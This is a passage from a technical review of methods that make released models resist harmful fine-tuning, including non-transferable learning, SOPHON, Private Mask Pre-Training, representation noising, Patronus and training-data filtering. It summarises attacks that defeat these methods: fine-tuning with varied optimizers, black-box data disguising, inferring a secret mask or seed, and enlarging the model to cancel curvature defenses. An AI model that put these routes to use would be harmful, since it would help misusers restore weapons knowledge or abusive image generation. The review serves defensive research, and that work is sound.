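The source-data results are the most worrying for anyone relying on a shortage of harmful examples to prevent misuse. Ordinary fine-tuning on source data achieved almost nothing against these four methods, but one specially designed attack succeeded against all of them without any target data. *Your Transferability Barrier Is Fragile* (Hong, Shen and Liu, 2024) had already reported target-domain improvements of up to 72% from this attack, using 10% of the source data. The paper also proposed a defense that was effective in its experiments.

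Hong and colleagues also found a problem for harmless users. A model trained with NTL often treats images from a domain it never saw in training as forbidden, even when they differ only slightly from the source. A clinic that replaced its scanner might therefore start getting wrong readings from a protected model.

In NTLBench, one technique for adapting a model with unlabeled data, and without its original training data, raised the target accuracy of a model trained with the original NTL method from 9.9% to 52.8%, more than any attack with labeled data did. Wang and colleagues had expected such techniques to be ineffective against NTL. Results varied widely, and two of the six techniques ruined the model without recovering any target accuracy. A misuser can try all six, since a failed attempt takes only some computing time and leaves the original file intact.

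*Non-transferable Pruning* gives another reason to distrust low figures for a particular attack, because the result can depend heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Its experiments include models trained on MNIST with USPS, a set of digits from envelopes, as the forbidden target. The attacker fine-tuned each whole model on 10% of the USPS data at three different learning rates. Against CUTI-domain, target accuracy was 56% at one rate and 96% at another. Against the original NTL method, it ranged from 60% to 79%. Testing at only one rate could have made a defense look much stronger than it was.

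The pruned model allowed at most 32% in the same test. To test whether a protected model is useful to an attacker, the researchers compared fine-tuning it with training a new model from scratch on the same target data. They plotted the accuracy of each against the amount of data and measured the area between the two curves. The area is positive if starting from the protected model helped the attacker and negative if it hindered them. For the original method and CUTI-domain, the area was positive for all 20 digit pairs. For the pruned models, it was negative for 16 of the 20, and the reported average over different pairs was −0.54.

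This is the best evidence that such a barrier can withstand fine-tuning on target data, but it comes from the method's inventors and mostly from tests on images of digits. Their results were weaker on two harder sets of ten classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, one of easily distinguished objects and the other of dog breeds. A pruned model meant to be useless for the dog breeds still reached 43.7% accuracy on them, compared with 64.8% for a model trained on dogs. A pruned model meant to be useless for the objects reached 68.7%, compared with 83.3% for a model trained on those objects. It is also unclear how many weights a developer could remove from a model that must stay good at thousands of tasks.

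An attacker can break the barrier even when the owner keeps the weights private and offers the model only through a server. In *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with only black-box access, who sees the model's scores for each class. Using 1% of the source data and some unlabeled target images, their attack raised target accuracy by up to 55.7 percentage points. In some cases it did better than earlier attacks that alter the weights.

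### A score that suits owners

NTLBench combines source accuracy (SA) and target accuracy (TA) into an overall score:

$$OA = \frac{SA + (100\% - TA)}{2}$$

This is sensible for an owner who wants a product that works where it should and fails elsewhere. It is much less suitable for judging a model after an attack, because a misuser may not care whether the source task still works. In one of the target-data attacks, fine-tuning the whole CUTI-domain model left it with 10.1% accuracy on the source and 8.8% on the target. The attack failed and ruined the model, which gives an overall score of 50.7%. The same attack succeeded on H-NTL, leaving 84.7% on the source and 53.3% on the target, but H-NTL's overall score is better, at 65.7%.

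The benchmark picks the most serious target-data and unlabeled-data attacks by target accuracy alone, but it uses the overall score to tune the methods, rank them before attack and pick the worst source-data attack. When the concern is misuse, source accuracy belongs in the assessment before release, because harmless users depend on it. After an attack, the useful figure is how well the model does the harmful task, preferably compared with how well the attacker could have done it without the model.

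### What the method requires

The target-specified version needs a collection of forbidden examples, usually with correct labels. Wang and colleagues used 8,000 images from each domain. Such examples are easy to collect for a commercial restriction, such as stopping a model from working on a rival's product photographs. Examples of misuse can be difficult or impossible to collect. In many countries it would be a crime for a developer to assemble child sexual abuse images for training, and new kinds of fraud appear after release, when the developer can no longer add them to the training. The barrier is supposed to extend to data similar to the examples, but its failure on plain handwriting shows that a model can remain useful on data its trainers did not anticipate.

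Most of the research also concerns a narrow kind of task. Of the eleven papers in the survey, nine assume that source and target share the same labels, and nearly all deal with image classification. The forbidden task is then the permitted task in a different visual style, such as reading the same ten digits on a new background. Harmful uses seldom differ from harmless ones in this way. A catalog picture of a cow and a fake nude of a neighbor have no set of labels in common, and an image generator does not choose from a list of labels at all. *Patronus* similarly argues that the related methods for resisting fine-tuning, most of them designed for simple classifiers, do not readily carry over to text-to-image models, because these have several interacting components and far more knowledge from pretraining.

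## Non-fine-tunable learning: making a model hard to retrain

Most NTL methods make the released model fail on the target domain but do little to keep it failing after further training. Non-fine-tunable learning aims to keep the model bad at the target domain even after fine-tuning. This is much closer to what preventing misuse requires, since anyone with the weights can fine-tune them. SOPHON (2024) is meant to resist fine-tuning on tasks that the defender names in advance, while Private Mask Pre-Training (2026) is meant to resist all fine-tuning by people who lack a secret. In their inventors' tests, both methods made fine-tuning less effective, but neither prevented it.

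### The aim

Deng and colleagues, who introduced the idea with SOPHON, write f_θ for a model with weights θ, φ for a fine-tuning procedure, and φ(f_θ) for the model that the procedure produces. The defender looks for weights that minimize

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A,\;\phi\sim\Phi}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\phi(f_\theta)(x)\big)\;+\;\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here A is the restricted (target) domain, S is the source domain, Φ is the range of fine-tuning procedures an attacker might use, and L is the error. The first term rewards errors in the restricted domain after fine-tuning. The second penalizes errors on the permitted task, and μ sets the balance between them.

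If φ leaves the model unchanged, φ(f_θ) is f_θ. Apart from a constant factor, the expression then becomes the source error minus a multiple of the target error. Most NTL methods follow this template, so NTL is the special case in which the attacker does no fine-tuning.

The general case is much harder, because fine-tuning consists of many small steps and no formula gives its result. Deng and colleagues also knew of no measurement on a model that reliably predicts how well it will do after fine-tuning, so the defender has to fine-tune the model to find out.

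### Simulated attackers inside the training

SOPHON starts from a finished model and repeats a cycle of suppression and repair 800 times:

1. It copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on the restricted task for 50 steps, as an attacker would. The learning rate and the number of examples per step vary at random, and some copies start with a new last layer.
2. After every step, it tests the copy on other examples from the restricted domain and adds the result to a running total.
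3. It adjusts the original weights so that copies fine-tuned from them would do worse.
4. It trains the adjusted model on the permitted task, to repair whatever the suppression damaged.

SOPHON adapts model-agnostic meta-learning, a technique for finding weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, to search for weights from which it learns a particular task slowly. Calculating the third step exactly would require tracing the effect of each weight through all 50 steps of fine-tuning, so Deng and colleagues use an approximation that takes less computation and accept that it may be less accurate.

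Making a classifier worse on purpose causes a further problem. Classifiers usually learn by minimizing the cross-entropy, which is −log ŷ_c, where ŷ_c is the probability the model gives to the correct class c. Let z_i be the model's raw score for class i, and let y_i be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient, which determines how strongly training pushes on each score, is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{CE}}{\partial z_i} = \hat y_i - y_i$$

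The cross-entropy gradient on the correct class's score has size 0.1 when the model gives that class a probability of 0.9, and 0.99 when the probability is 0.01. In ordinary training, the gradient therefore shrinks as the model improves. A defender who maximizes the cross-entropy makes the model worse, so the gradient grows. Because the error also has no upper limit, training easily becomes unstable. In Deng and colleagues' failed runs, the loss jumped abruptly or stopped being a valid number.

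They replace it with the inverse cross-entropy, −log(1 − ŷ_c), and minimize that. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{ICE}}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases}\hat y_c & \text{if } i=c\\[4pt] -\dfrac{\hat y_i\,\hat y_c}{1-\hat y_c} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Now the gradient for the correct class's score has a magnitude of 0.9 when the model gives that class a probability of 0.9, and 0.01 when that probability has fallen to 0.01. Every part of the gradient shrinks to zero as ŷ_c does, so training stabilizes once the model is reliably wrong. The researchers used this loss and a second one more than 200 times without seeing any instability.

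The second loss pushes the model toward giving all C classes the same probability. Its gradient, ŷ_i − 1/C, doesn't depend on the correct label, so the defender needs only unlabeled examples. With pictures of faces, this loss suppresses every kind of classification, whereas the inverse cross-entropy with race labels suppresses racial classification and can leave other uses of the pictures intact. For image generators, which learn by predicting the noise in a picture, SOPHON trains the model to predict zero on restricted pictures.

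### Twenty epochs, and thirty more

In the main experiment, Deng and colleagues protected an image classifier trained on ten easy classes of photographs, with CIFAR-10 as the restricted task. They gave half of the CIFAR-10 training images to the defender and half to the attacker. After 20 epochs (passes through the data), the attacker's model reached 10.4% to 15.2% accuracy, depending on which layers were retrained, while guessing gives 10%. A model trained from scratch reached 62.7%, and the unprotected model reached about 85% when the attacker fine-tuned all its weights. A model protected with the original NTL method did as well as the unprotected one. Deng and colleagues' method lowered accuracy on the permitted task only from 99.6% to 96.2%.

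The result held for four other restricted datasets and for five network designs, with accuracy below 20% each time. The result was weaker for image generation. The researchers restricted a generator from making faces and measured its error after fine-tuning on celebrity photographs. The error fell from 0.990 to 0.705 over 20 epochs, compared with 0.479 for a generator trained from scratch. The protected generator was useless for faces at that point but still improving.

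Most of these tests used one optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With two others, Adam and Adadelta, accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 50.2% and 56.4% after 20 epochs. After another 30 epochs it rose to 75.6% and 78.8%, which is better than the attacker could have done by training from scratch. The researchers point out that this took about ten times as long, 40 to 50 epochs instead of three or four. They had defined success partly by the attacker's effort, so by that measure the defense still worked. But an attacker can manage ten times the training when the model is a small classifier.

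The simulated attacks also used Adam, so the defense failed against a method it had trained on, most likely because this attack was much longer. The simulated attacks stopped after 50 steps, while 50 epochs in this experiment come to about 12,500 steps. Simulating attacks of that length in every cycle would take an enormous amount of compute.

The averages also hide some failures. With a third optimizer, Adagrad, the longer attack averaged 49.8% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 32 points. Some runs must have overcome the protection almost completely while others stayed near guessing, and a misuser can start several runs and keep the best.

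### What happened in NTLBench

The NTLBench tests in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* included SOPHON and gave a much worse result. When the attacker fine-tuned all the weights on labeled target data, target accuracy rose from 24.8% to 72.9%. That was the highest figure for any of the five methods under this kind of attack, although SOPHON was the only one of the five designed to resist it. Retraining only the last layer achieved nothing. The two experiments differ in several ways:

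| | Deng and colleagues | NTLBench |
|---|---|---|
| Network | CAFormer, 54 million weights | VGG-13 |
| Permitted and restricted tasks | Different classes | The same ten classes in two datasets |
| Attacker's share of the training data | Half | A tenth |
| Length of attack | 20 epochs | Up to 50 epochs |
| Permitted accuracy, unprotected and protected | 99.6%, 96.2% | 88.2%, 69.5% |
| Restricted accuracy before attack | 10.0% | 24.8% |
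| Restricted accuracy after fine-tuning all weights | 13.3% to 15.2% | 68.5% to 72.9% |

The attacker in NTLBench succeeded with a smaller fraction of the data, so the amount of data can't be the explanation. The shared classes are probably part of it, because a model that has to recognize cats in one set of photographs keeps most of what it needs to recognize cats in another. SOPHON's results support this, since ordinary fine-tuning on the permitted data alone raised its target accuracy to 38.1%.

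The protection was also incomplete before the attack. The model could still do some of the restricted task and had lost almost 19 points on its permitted one. According to the survey, SOPHON needs "an extremely high number of training epochs", but the benchmark used at most 50 for each method, so the version tested may have been undertrained. The network design cannot fully explain the result, because a VGG network in Deng and colleagues' own tests reached only 18.0% after 20 epochs of fine-tuning.

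NTLBench does not report the accuracy of a model that the attacker trained from scratch on the same data, so it shows that the restricted ability came back but not how much starting from the protected model contributed. Still, 72.9% is close to what Deng and colleagues themselves found when they ran the attack for longer. The figures below 20% appear to reflect a delay that depends on the attacker's choice of optimizer.

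### Private Mask Pre-Training

In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) object to SOPHON on other grounds. (Ziyao Wang led this work, and Lixu Wang led the original work on NTL.) They argue that a developer cannot know what people will do with a released model, and so cannot collect examples of every task to forbid. They want to make all unauthorized fine-tuning unproductive. Their reasons include both ownership and misuse: users who adapt a free model capture value that its trainer might have earned, and some retrain it on violent or extremist material.

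Their method, Private Mask Pre-Training, has to begin before the model exists. The developer trains a new network briefly and notes which weights have the largest gradients. The top 70% form the mask, a list that marks each weight as in or out. Once the list has almost stopped changing from one step to the next, the developer fixes it, keeps it secret, and trains only the weights on it:

$$\theta_i \;\leftarrow\; \theta_i - \eta\, m_i\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

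Here θ_i is the i-th weight, η is the learning rate, and m_i is 1 if the weight is in the mask and 0 otherwise. The other 30% keep their random starting values but still take part in every calculation, so the trained weights adapt to them. The developer then releases all the weights without saying which ones were trained.

Someone with the mask can fine-tune only the trained weights. Anyone else has to change the whole model, including the random part on which the trained part depends. Wang and colleagues expect this to damage the model, and support the idea with an approximation of the pre-training error after one fine-tuning step g:

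$$L(\theta-\eta g)\approx L(\theta)-\eta\,\langle\nabla L,\,g\rangle+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}Hg$$

H measures how sharply the error curves around the released weights. They assume that the error curves upward along the untrained weights, so the last term adds to it. But they concede that the middle term can raise or lower the error, and for very small steps it is usually larger than the last term. L also measures error on general text, not on the attacker's task. So the argument shows at most that unauthorized fine-tuning harms the model's general ability, which someone misusing the model for one narrow purpose might accept.

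The experiments measure new tasks directly. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of language models, with and without the mask, and fine-tuned them on a standard set of language tests. These are some of the scores for the larger pair, which has the design of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights:

| Test | With mask, before fine-tuning | With mask, after unauthorized fine-tuning | Without mask, after the same fine-tuning |
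|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 50.7% | 63.8% | 79.4% |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 50.8% | 76.0% | 83.1% |
| QQP (are two questions the same?) | 38.7% | 78.2% | 86.5% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 40.2% | 69.4% | 71.3% |

Of the nine tests, QNLI shows the widest gap between the two models after fine-tuning. Unauthorized fine-tuning still raised the masked model's score by about 13 points, compared with about 29 for the ordinary model, so the mask removed a little over half of the benefit. On the film reviews, an attacker kept more than three quarters of the benefit. On two tests outside the table, fine-tuning the masked model lowered its accuracy, from 63.7% to 61.6% in judging grammar and from 53.8% to 46.6% in judging whether one sentence follows from another, though the ordinary model also gained less than two points on the second.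 Changing the learning rate or training for longer did not recover the lost benefit in the researchers' tests, which is a better result than SOPHON's.

It is less clear whether the method preserves the released model's quality. The models were trained on only about 164 million tokens (words or parts of words), which is tiny for a network of this size. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, point out that both versions score near chance before fine-tuning, which is 50% on QNLI, so comparing them can hardly reveal any loss of quality. A model with so little training may also respond to fine-tuning differently from one that people would want to misuse.

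Wang and colleagues report that fine-tuning with the mask matched or beat fine-tuning without it, but only partly made up for the damage. Even authorized users would therefore get worse results than from an ordinary open model.

The protection depends on keeping the mask secret. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot find the mask from the sizes of the gradients, because those of trained and untrained weights overlap. But their chart of this overlap omits gradients close to zero, which they say belong mostly to untrained weights and which could be the most informative. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the sizes of the weights or the curvature of the error might also reveal the mask.

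The random starting values are another weak point. Computers generate them from a number called a seed, so anyone who knew the seed and the software could reproduce the values and find the untrained weights, which would still match them. Wang and colleagues state that they used the seed 42 in their experiments. Disclosing the seed is harmless in research, but a developer would have to keep it as secret as the mask.

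### One task or all of them

A defender who blocks a named task needs a list of forbidden tasks, examples of each, and a good guess at how attackers will train. As with target-specified NTL, some harmful examples are illegal or impossible to collect. But the defender can start from a finished model, and harmless users may keep most of their freedom to fine-tune it. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* formalizes this freedom as "trainability", which requires a protected model to learn any harmless task in about as many steps as an unprotected one. Deng and colleagues measured only performance on the original task, not trainability, so a SOPHON model might also be slow to learn harmless tasks such as drawing cows.

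Task-specific methods can work without simulating attacks. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) slows fine-tuning on the harmful task by giving that task's error a high condition number, which is the ratio of the error's steepest curvature to its shallowest. For example, the error ½(1000a² + b²), where a and b are two weights, has a condition number of 1,000. The steep curvature along a limits the learning rate the attacker can use. At a learning rate of 0.001, b shrinks by only 0.1% a step and needs almost 700 steps to halve.

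However, the same learning rate takes a to zero in a single step. If both weights start at 1, that step cuts the error from 500.5 to about 0.5, despite the large condition number. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* identifies this gap and proposes placing the released model on a plateau, where the harmful gradients are small to begin with. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) similarly tries to prevent a language model from learning a designated ability from new data, while keeping the model useful otherwise.

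Blocking all fine-tuning requires no list of tasks to block and no harmful examples, and an attacker cannot get around it by choosing a task the developer didn't foresee. But it prevents legitimate users, such as a farm supplier, from fine-tuning the model as well as harassers. It can also demand a lot of the developer. Private Mask Pre-Training requires the developer to train the model from scratch in a restricted way, keep the mask secret, and decide who should get a copy of it. If one authorized user leaks the mask, anyone can fine-tune the model as an authorized user would.

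Sakamoto and colleagues, most of them at Apple, developed a method that doesn't rely on a secret. It replaces certain blocks in a finished language model with long chains of very thin layers that compute nearly the same result. Running the model requires only the latest result in the chain, but training requires keeping or recomputing all the intermediate ones. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, fine-tuning the locked version to its best result took at least 6.4 times as much computation as getting the same result from the original. The locked version also scored a few points lower on most tests of knowledge and reasoning.

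A factor of 6.4 could matter to a company that retrains large models. But if a similar lock slowed fine-tuning of the harasser's image model by the same factor, his fifteen minutes of fine-tuning would only become about an hour and a half.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also identifies a theoretical limit. It presents a method that slows training on any task by altering the weights without changing the model's answers. When the alteration was strong enough, the method withstood ordinary fine-tuning at every learning rate tested. But the paper proves that a knowledgeable attacker can undo this method, and a broad class of others that work by slowing training, using resources that grow only in proportion to the size of the model. It concludes that such methods may prevent accidents and deter people with little skill or money,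 but cannot provide security against determined attackers.

The lock from Sakamoto and colleagues changes the network's structure, and they found no way around it that takes little compute. An attacker can still reverse the procedure by training ordinary blocks to imitate the thin chains, which takes roughly as much compute as the locking did. They argue that doing this efficiently requires data similar to the provider's, which outsiders lack. But they didn't develop Qwen3 themselves, and they locked it using a published collection of web text. Also, only one person has to reverse the lock, and can then give the unlocked model to everyone else.

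## Can harmful requests be treated as an unauthorized domain?

*Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* proposes a simple way to adapt ownership protection to prevent misuse. A developer would use alignment data, the examples that teach a language model acceptable behavior, as the source domain and harmful data as the target domain. According to the survey, "all existing NTL approaches" could then defend a model against harmful fine-tuning. If so, safety researchers could reuse these methods by changing only the training data.

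The survey reports no experiment on this. Its benchmark contains only image classifiers, and it introduces the idea with online services that let customers fine-tune a company's model on their own data. Such a company keeps the weights and can still inspect the result or withdraw it. For a model that anyone can download, the proposal depends on five premises:

1. Examples can specify the harm.
2. A model that fails on those examples also fails on harmful tasks that the developer did not include.
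3. The failure survives fine-tuning.
4. Training can separate harmful skill from useful skill.
5. The model cannot regain the skill from documents or tools that its user supplies.

Experiments support the proposal most for specialized technical knowledge, and least for tasks any capable language model can do, such as writing insults or phishing emails. Even a model that lacks the technical knowledge can often use a document that contains it.

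### What earlier defenses share with NTL

Researchers worried about misuse had already developed similar methods. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, gave the example of a government that adapts a public language model to identify dissidents. They proposed task blocking, which trains a model so that people can still adapt it to useful tasks but would do better to train a new model from scratch for a chosen harmful task. SOPHON has the same aim and also simulates the attacker's fine-tuning during training, which is the central technique in both. In a small experiment, Henderson and colleagues largely prevented a language model from learning to identify people's gender, while leaving it able to classify their professions. Simpler training penalties, without the simulated fine-tuning, did little to make the attack harder.

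Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, came closer to NTL, and the survey counts their method as a form of it. Their training minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{harmless}} - \beta\, L_{\text{harmful}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{noise}}$$

The first two terms are the model's errors on harmless and harmful text, and together they form the basic NTL objective in different notation. D_noise is the distance between random noise and the model's internal representations of harmful text, and α and β are weights. The researchers measure this distance with the maximum mean discrepancy, which the original NTL method uses to increase the distance between two domains. Here, training reduces the distance at every layer until the representations of harmful text resemble noise. The researchers also cite a theorem by Wang and colleagues that raising the error reduces the information a representation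 contains about the correct output. The original NTL method relies on the same theorem.

They also tested the first two terms without the third, so their experiment comes close to testing the survey's claim directly. They fine-tuned protected versions of Llama 2, an open chat model, on harmful questions and answers, then used a classifier to score how harmful the model's answers were.

| Defense | Before attack | Weakest attack (1,000 examples) | Strongest attack (10,000 examples) |
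|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| More safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Basic NTL objective | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Representation noising | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The basic objective helped against the weakest attack but was useless against the strongest. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues suspect that the objective leaves the structure of harmful text intact inside the model, so fine-tuning quickly recovers it. Most NTL methods also act only on outputs, so the claim that any of them would suffice looks wrong. Some act on internal representations, but this experiment did not test those.

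A third method, TAR, again used simulated attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) applied it to knowledge useful for weapons and to refusing harmful requests, and presented it as the first defense to withstand rigorous attempts to break it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, groups self-destructing models with representation noising as attempts to stop attackers from recovering harmful information.

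### Describing harm by example

In most NTL experiments, an image's visual style shows which domain it belongs to, but with language, the same request can belong to both domains. Alignment data may pair a request for a phishing email with a refusal, while the harmful data pairs it with the email. The original NTL objective multiplies its penalty by the distance between the two domains' representations. If both domains contained the same requests and a developer measured the distance on the requests alone, both the distance and the penalty would be zero. Comparing requests together with their responses would avoid this, but it would train the model to tell good answers from bad ones, which is a different task from recognizing a domain.

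Often the text does not show whether a request is harmful either. An email asking customers to confirm their account details is routine if their bank sends it and fraud if a stranger does. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a study of keeping knowledge of dangerous biology out of a language model, acknowledge that any boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behavior leaves gray areas that people can exploit. They set the problem aside and use an existing set of test questions to define harm.

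That is more reasonable for biology than for fraud, because experts can say which laboratory topics worry them, but it is still expensive. The test O'Brien and colleagues used, WMDP-Bio, belongs to a larger collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. WMDP-Bio is also a deliberate proxy, testing knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Few people could write the dangerous material, and nobody should publish it, so a developer who trains a model to fail WMDP-Bio has to hope that the failure extends to that material.

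### Harms the developer did not list

Representation noising does extend to some harms it was not trained on. Its main experiment used harmful questions from a dataset with 14 categories, such as animal abuse and violent crime, and the defense also worked against attacks that used parts of the dataset left out of its training. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues limit this claim to examples from the same distribution, meaning the same general kind of data, so it might not cover a new type of fraud. They also tried to include malicious code but gave up because the models they wanted to protect wrote it without any attack.

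Harmful behavior can spread between topics more easily than protection does. Bengio and colleagues describe models that were fine-tuned to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice about unrelated subjects. An attacker may therefore be able to make a model harmful without using the forbidden examples, by training it on something the developer didn't think to block.

### Several hundred steps

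Developers of these defenses often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. A 2026 review by Casper and colleagues found that in tests by other researchers, the best defenses lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and many failed within dozens. Each step usually processes several examples, so the gap between these figures is smaller than it looks. Models that lasted longer tended to lose general knowledge and fluency.

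Rosati, Zeng and colleagues ran one such comparison on WMDP-Bio, counting the steps an attacker needed to raise each model's score above 60%. At the highest learning rate they tried, the attacker needed 10 steps for an unprotected model, 33 for one protected with representation noising and 66 for one protected with TAR. At the lowest rate, the attacker needed 93 steps for the unprotected model, but both protected models were still below 60% after 510 steps, the longest run. As with the NTL methods, testing at a single learning rate could mislead.

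Casper and colleagues doubt that even a large improvement in defenses would be enough. Fine-tuning for thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so an attack could remain affordable even if a defense became ten times stronger. They still see room for progress because most methods that simulate attackers train against only a narrow range of attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) scales up the simulated attacks, while *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defenses weaken as training continues.

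### Patronus and image generators

Harassers use image generators, and *Patronus* applies non-fine-tunable learning to one, Stable Diffusion. Several of SOPHON's developers also worked on *Patronus*, which groups NTL, SOPHON and self-destructing models into one family under the name "protective denial learning".

Stable Diffusion first composes a picture in compressed form, then a decoder turns it into pixels. Patronus trains the decoder to produce a blank image whenever the compressed picture is pornographic. A user can delete a separate filter and still generate pictures, but can't generate them without a decoder. Patronus then trains both the decoder and the component that composes the picture to resist simulated attacks that use various optimizers and learning rates. This training has to happen before the model's first release, because anyone who has the original decoder can put it back.

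In the team's tests, which fine-tuned models on 200 captioned pictures, one earlier defense failed after about two steps and another after about ten. Patronus kept working for up to 500 steps and 2,000 pictures. Beyond that, the model occasionally produced unsafe images again. Picture quality on harmless requests barely changed.

The team puts the increase at 10 times the data and 25 times the computation. But the original attack was so small that one person could still carry out the larger version. Results were also mixed when Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested a different method, IMMA, on an image generator that had mostly lost the ability to draw nudity. After fine-tuning, the generator drew nudity in 119 of 205 test images without IMMA, and in 62 with it.

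Patronus assumes that safe and unsafe images have clearly different distributions. This is plausible for pornography. If training a model to fail on adult pornography also makes it fail on images of child abuse, the method may help with material that developers cannot legally collect, but Patronus did not test this. The assumption is much weaker for other harms. A generator that cannot draw nudity would stop a man from making nude pictures of his neighbor, but it would also fail people who need medical illustrations. It would still produce a fake photograph of her stealing from a shop, because nothing in that picture looks unsafe.

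### Why slowing the attacker has limits

One could blame the short life of these defenses on poor design, but the limit that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues proved applies to better designs too. They treat each defense as an attempt to increase the number of steps an attacker needs. For a smooth, bowl-shaped error, the best method that uses only gradients needs roughly

$$k \approx \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}}$$

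steps to come within ε of the lowest error. Here θ₀ stands for the released weights, θ* for the weights the attacker is looking for, and L for the steepest curvature of the error.

One way to increase k is to release weights that are far from the ones the attacker wants. But a large pretrained model's weights are already close to ones that do most tasks well, and methods that try to increase the distance by maximizing error on the harmful task have worked badly. A defender could also try to trap the attacker at weights that do the harmful task badly and that small changes cannot improve. Such traps are rare in large networks and extremely hard to find, and the randomness of ordinary training can free an attacker from them.

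That leaves the curvature, which the condition-number method also uses. Increasing L by a factor of 10,000 multiplies the number of steps by 100. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues' own method, SpecDef, raises the curvature by making some weight matrices stretch their inputs much more and adding layers that cancel the stretching. When the stretching is strong enough, ordinary fine-tuning ruins the model before teaching it anything.

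The limit follows from two results. Under standard assumptions, a defender can make the curvature arbitrarily high only by increasing how much the weight matrices stretch their inputs. An attacker who understands this can reduce a stretching factor of M to the k-th root of M by making the model about k times as large. (This k is unrelated to the number of steps.) For example, if the defender chose a factor of one million, the attacker could reduce it to 100 by making the model about three times as large. The defender can multiply the factor again, but the model size the attacker needs grows much more slowly than the factor.

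In an experiment on a language model with 360 million weights, undoing the strongest protection meant enlarging the model to about 5 billion weights. The memory needed for training rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, still far below the 24 gigabytes that people already use to customize image generators.

These proofs are about training speed. An attacker who restores normal speed must still supply any facts the model never learned, so the limits matter less if the developer left those facts out of the training data.

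### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out material related to biological weapons. Their two-stage filter first searches every document for terms that another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. In the main training data, about 92% of documents pass without further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labeled by experts, then checks the rest. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document that the word search flags. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

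A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, while guessing among the four choices should give 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a version in which the model does not see the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not suffer.

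O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defenses. The models still showed substantial resistance after training on weapons-related biology for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it did in models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles how a finished model processes harmful text. This result is encouraging because a specially designed attack in the NTL experiments recovered forbidden abilities using only permitted data.

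O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which would cost around $100 if each rents for $3 an hour. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, because producing it might take tens of thousands of dollars and help from experts. Once someone shares such data, though, later attackers pay only for the computing.

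Withstanding 10,000 steps also doesn't guarantee resistance to other attacks. In the comparison by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, a filtered model from this project passed 60% on WMDP-Bio after about 126 steps at the highest learning rate. It lasted longer than representation noising or TAR, but for far fewer than 10,000 steps. The two experiments used different learning rates and scored the test differently, so their step counts are not directly comparable. Casper and colleagues also mention an ineffective attempt at filtering for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and suggest that implementation details may matter a great deal. Casper and O'Brien led both that review and *Deep Ignorance*, so they are well placed to judge.

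Filtering differs from NTL because the model never learns the forbidden skill, so nobody has to train it to fail. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false biology to the training data, much as some NTL methods teach a classifier specific wrong labels. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the weapons questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

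### Skills with two uses

Filtering training data seems to work for facts but much less well for behavior. O'Brien and colleagues tested another project's models, which had been trained on data cleared of toxic text, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They argue that precise scientific facts come from a few documents and can be removed with them, while abusive behavior takes no special knowledge, so a model that writes well can learn it quickly. Two other groups found that exposure to harmful text sometimes makes a model safer, perhaps because a model needs to recognize bad behavior to avoid it.

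This is a problem for the survey's proposal, because much of what alignment data covers is behavior of this kind. Refusing to write a phishing email is a habit, while writing one draws on the ability to write ordinary letters. Training can remove or strengthen the habit, but removing the ability would also leave the model unable to write legitimate emails to a bank's customers.

Computer security is harder still, because attackers and defenders need largely the same expertise. Bengio and colleagues point out that strong coding ability is commercially valuable and also useful for breaking into networks. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security as a case where nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate the two.

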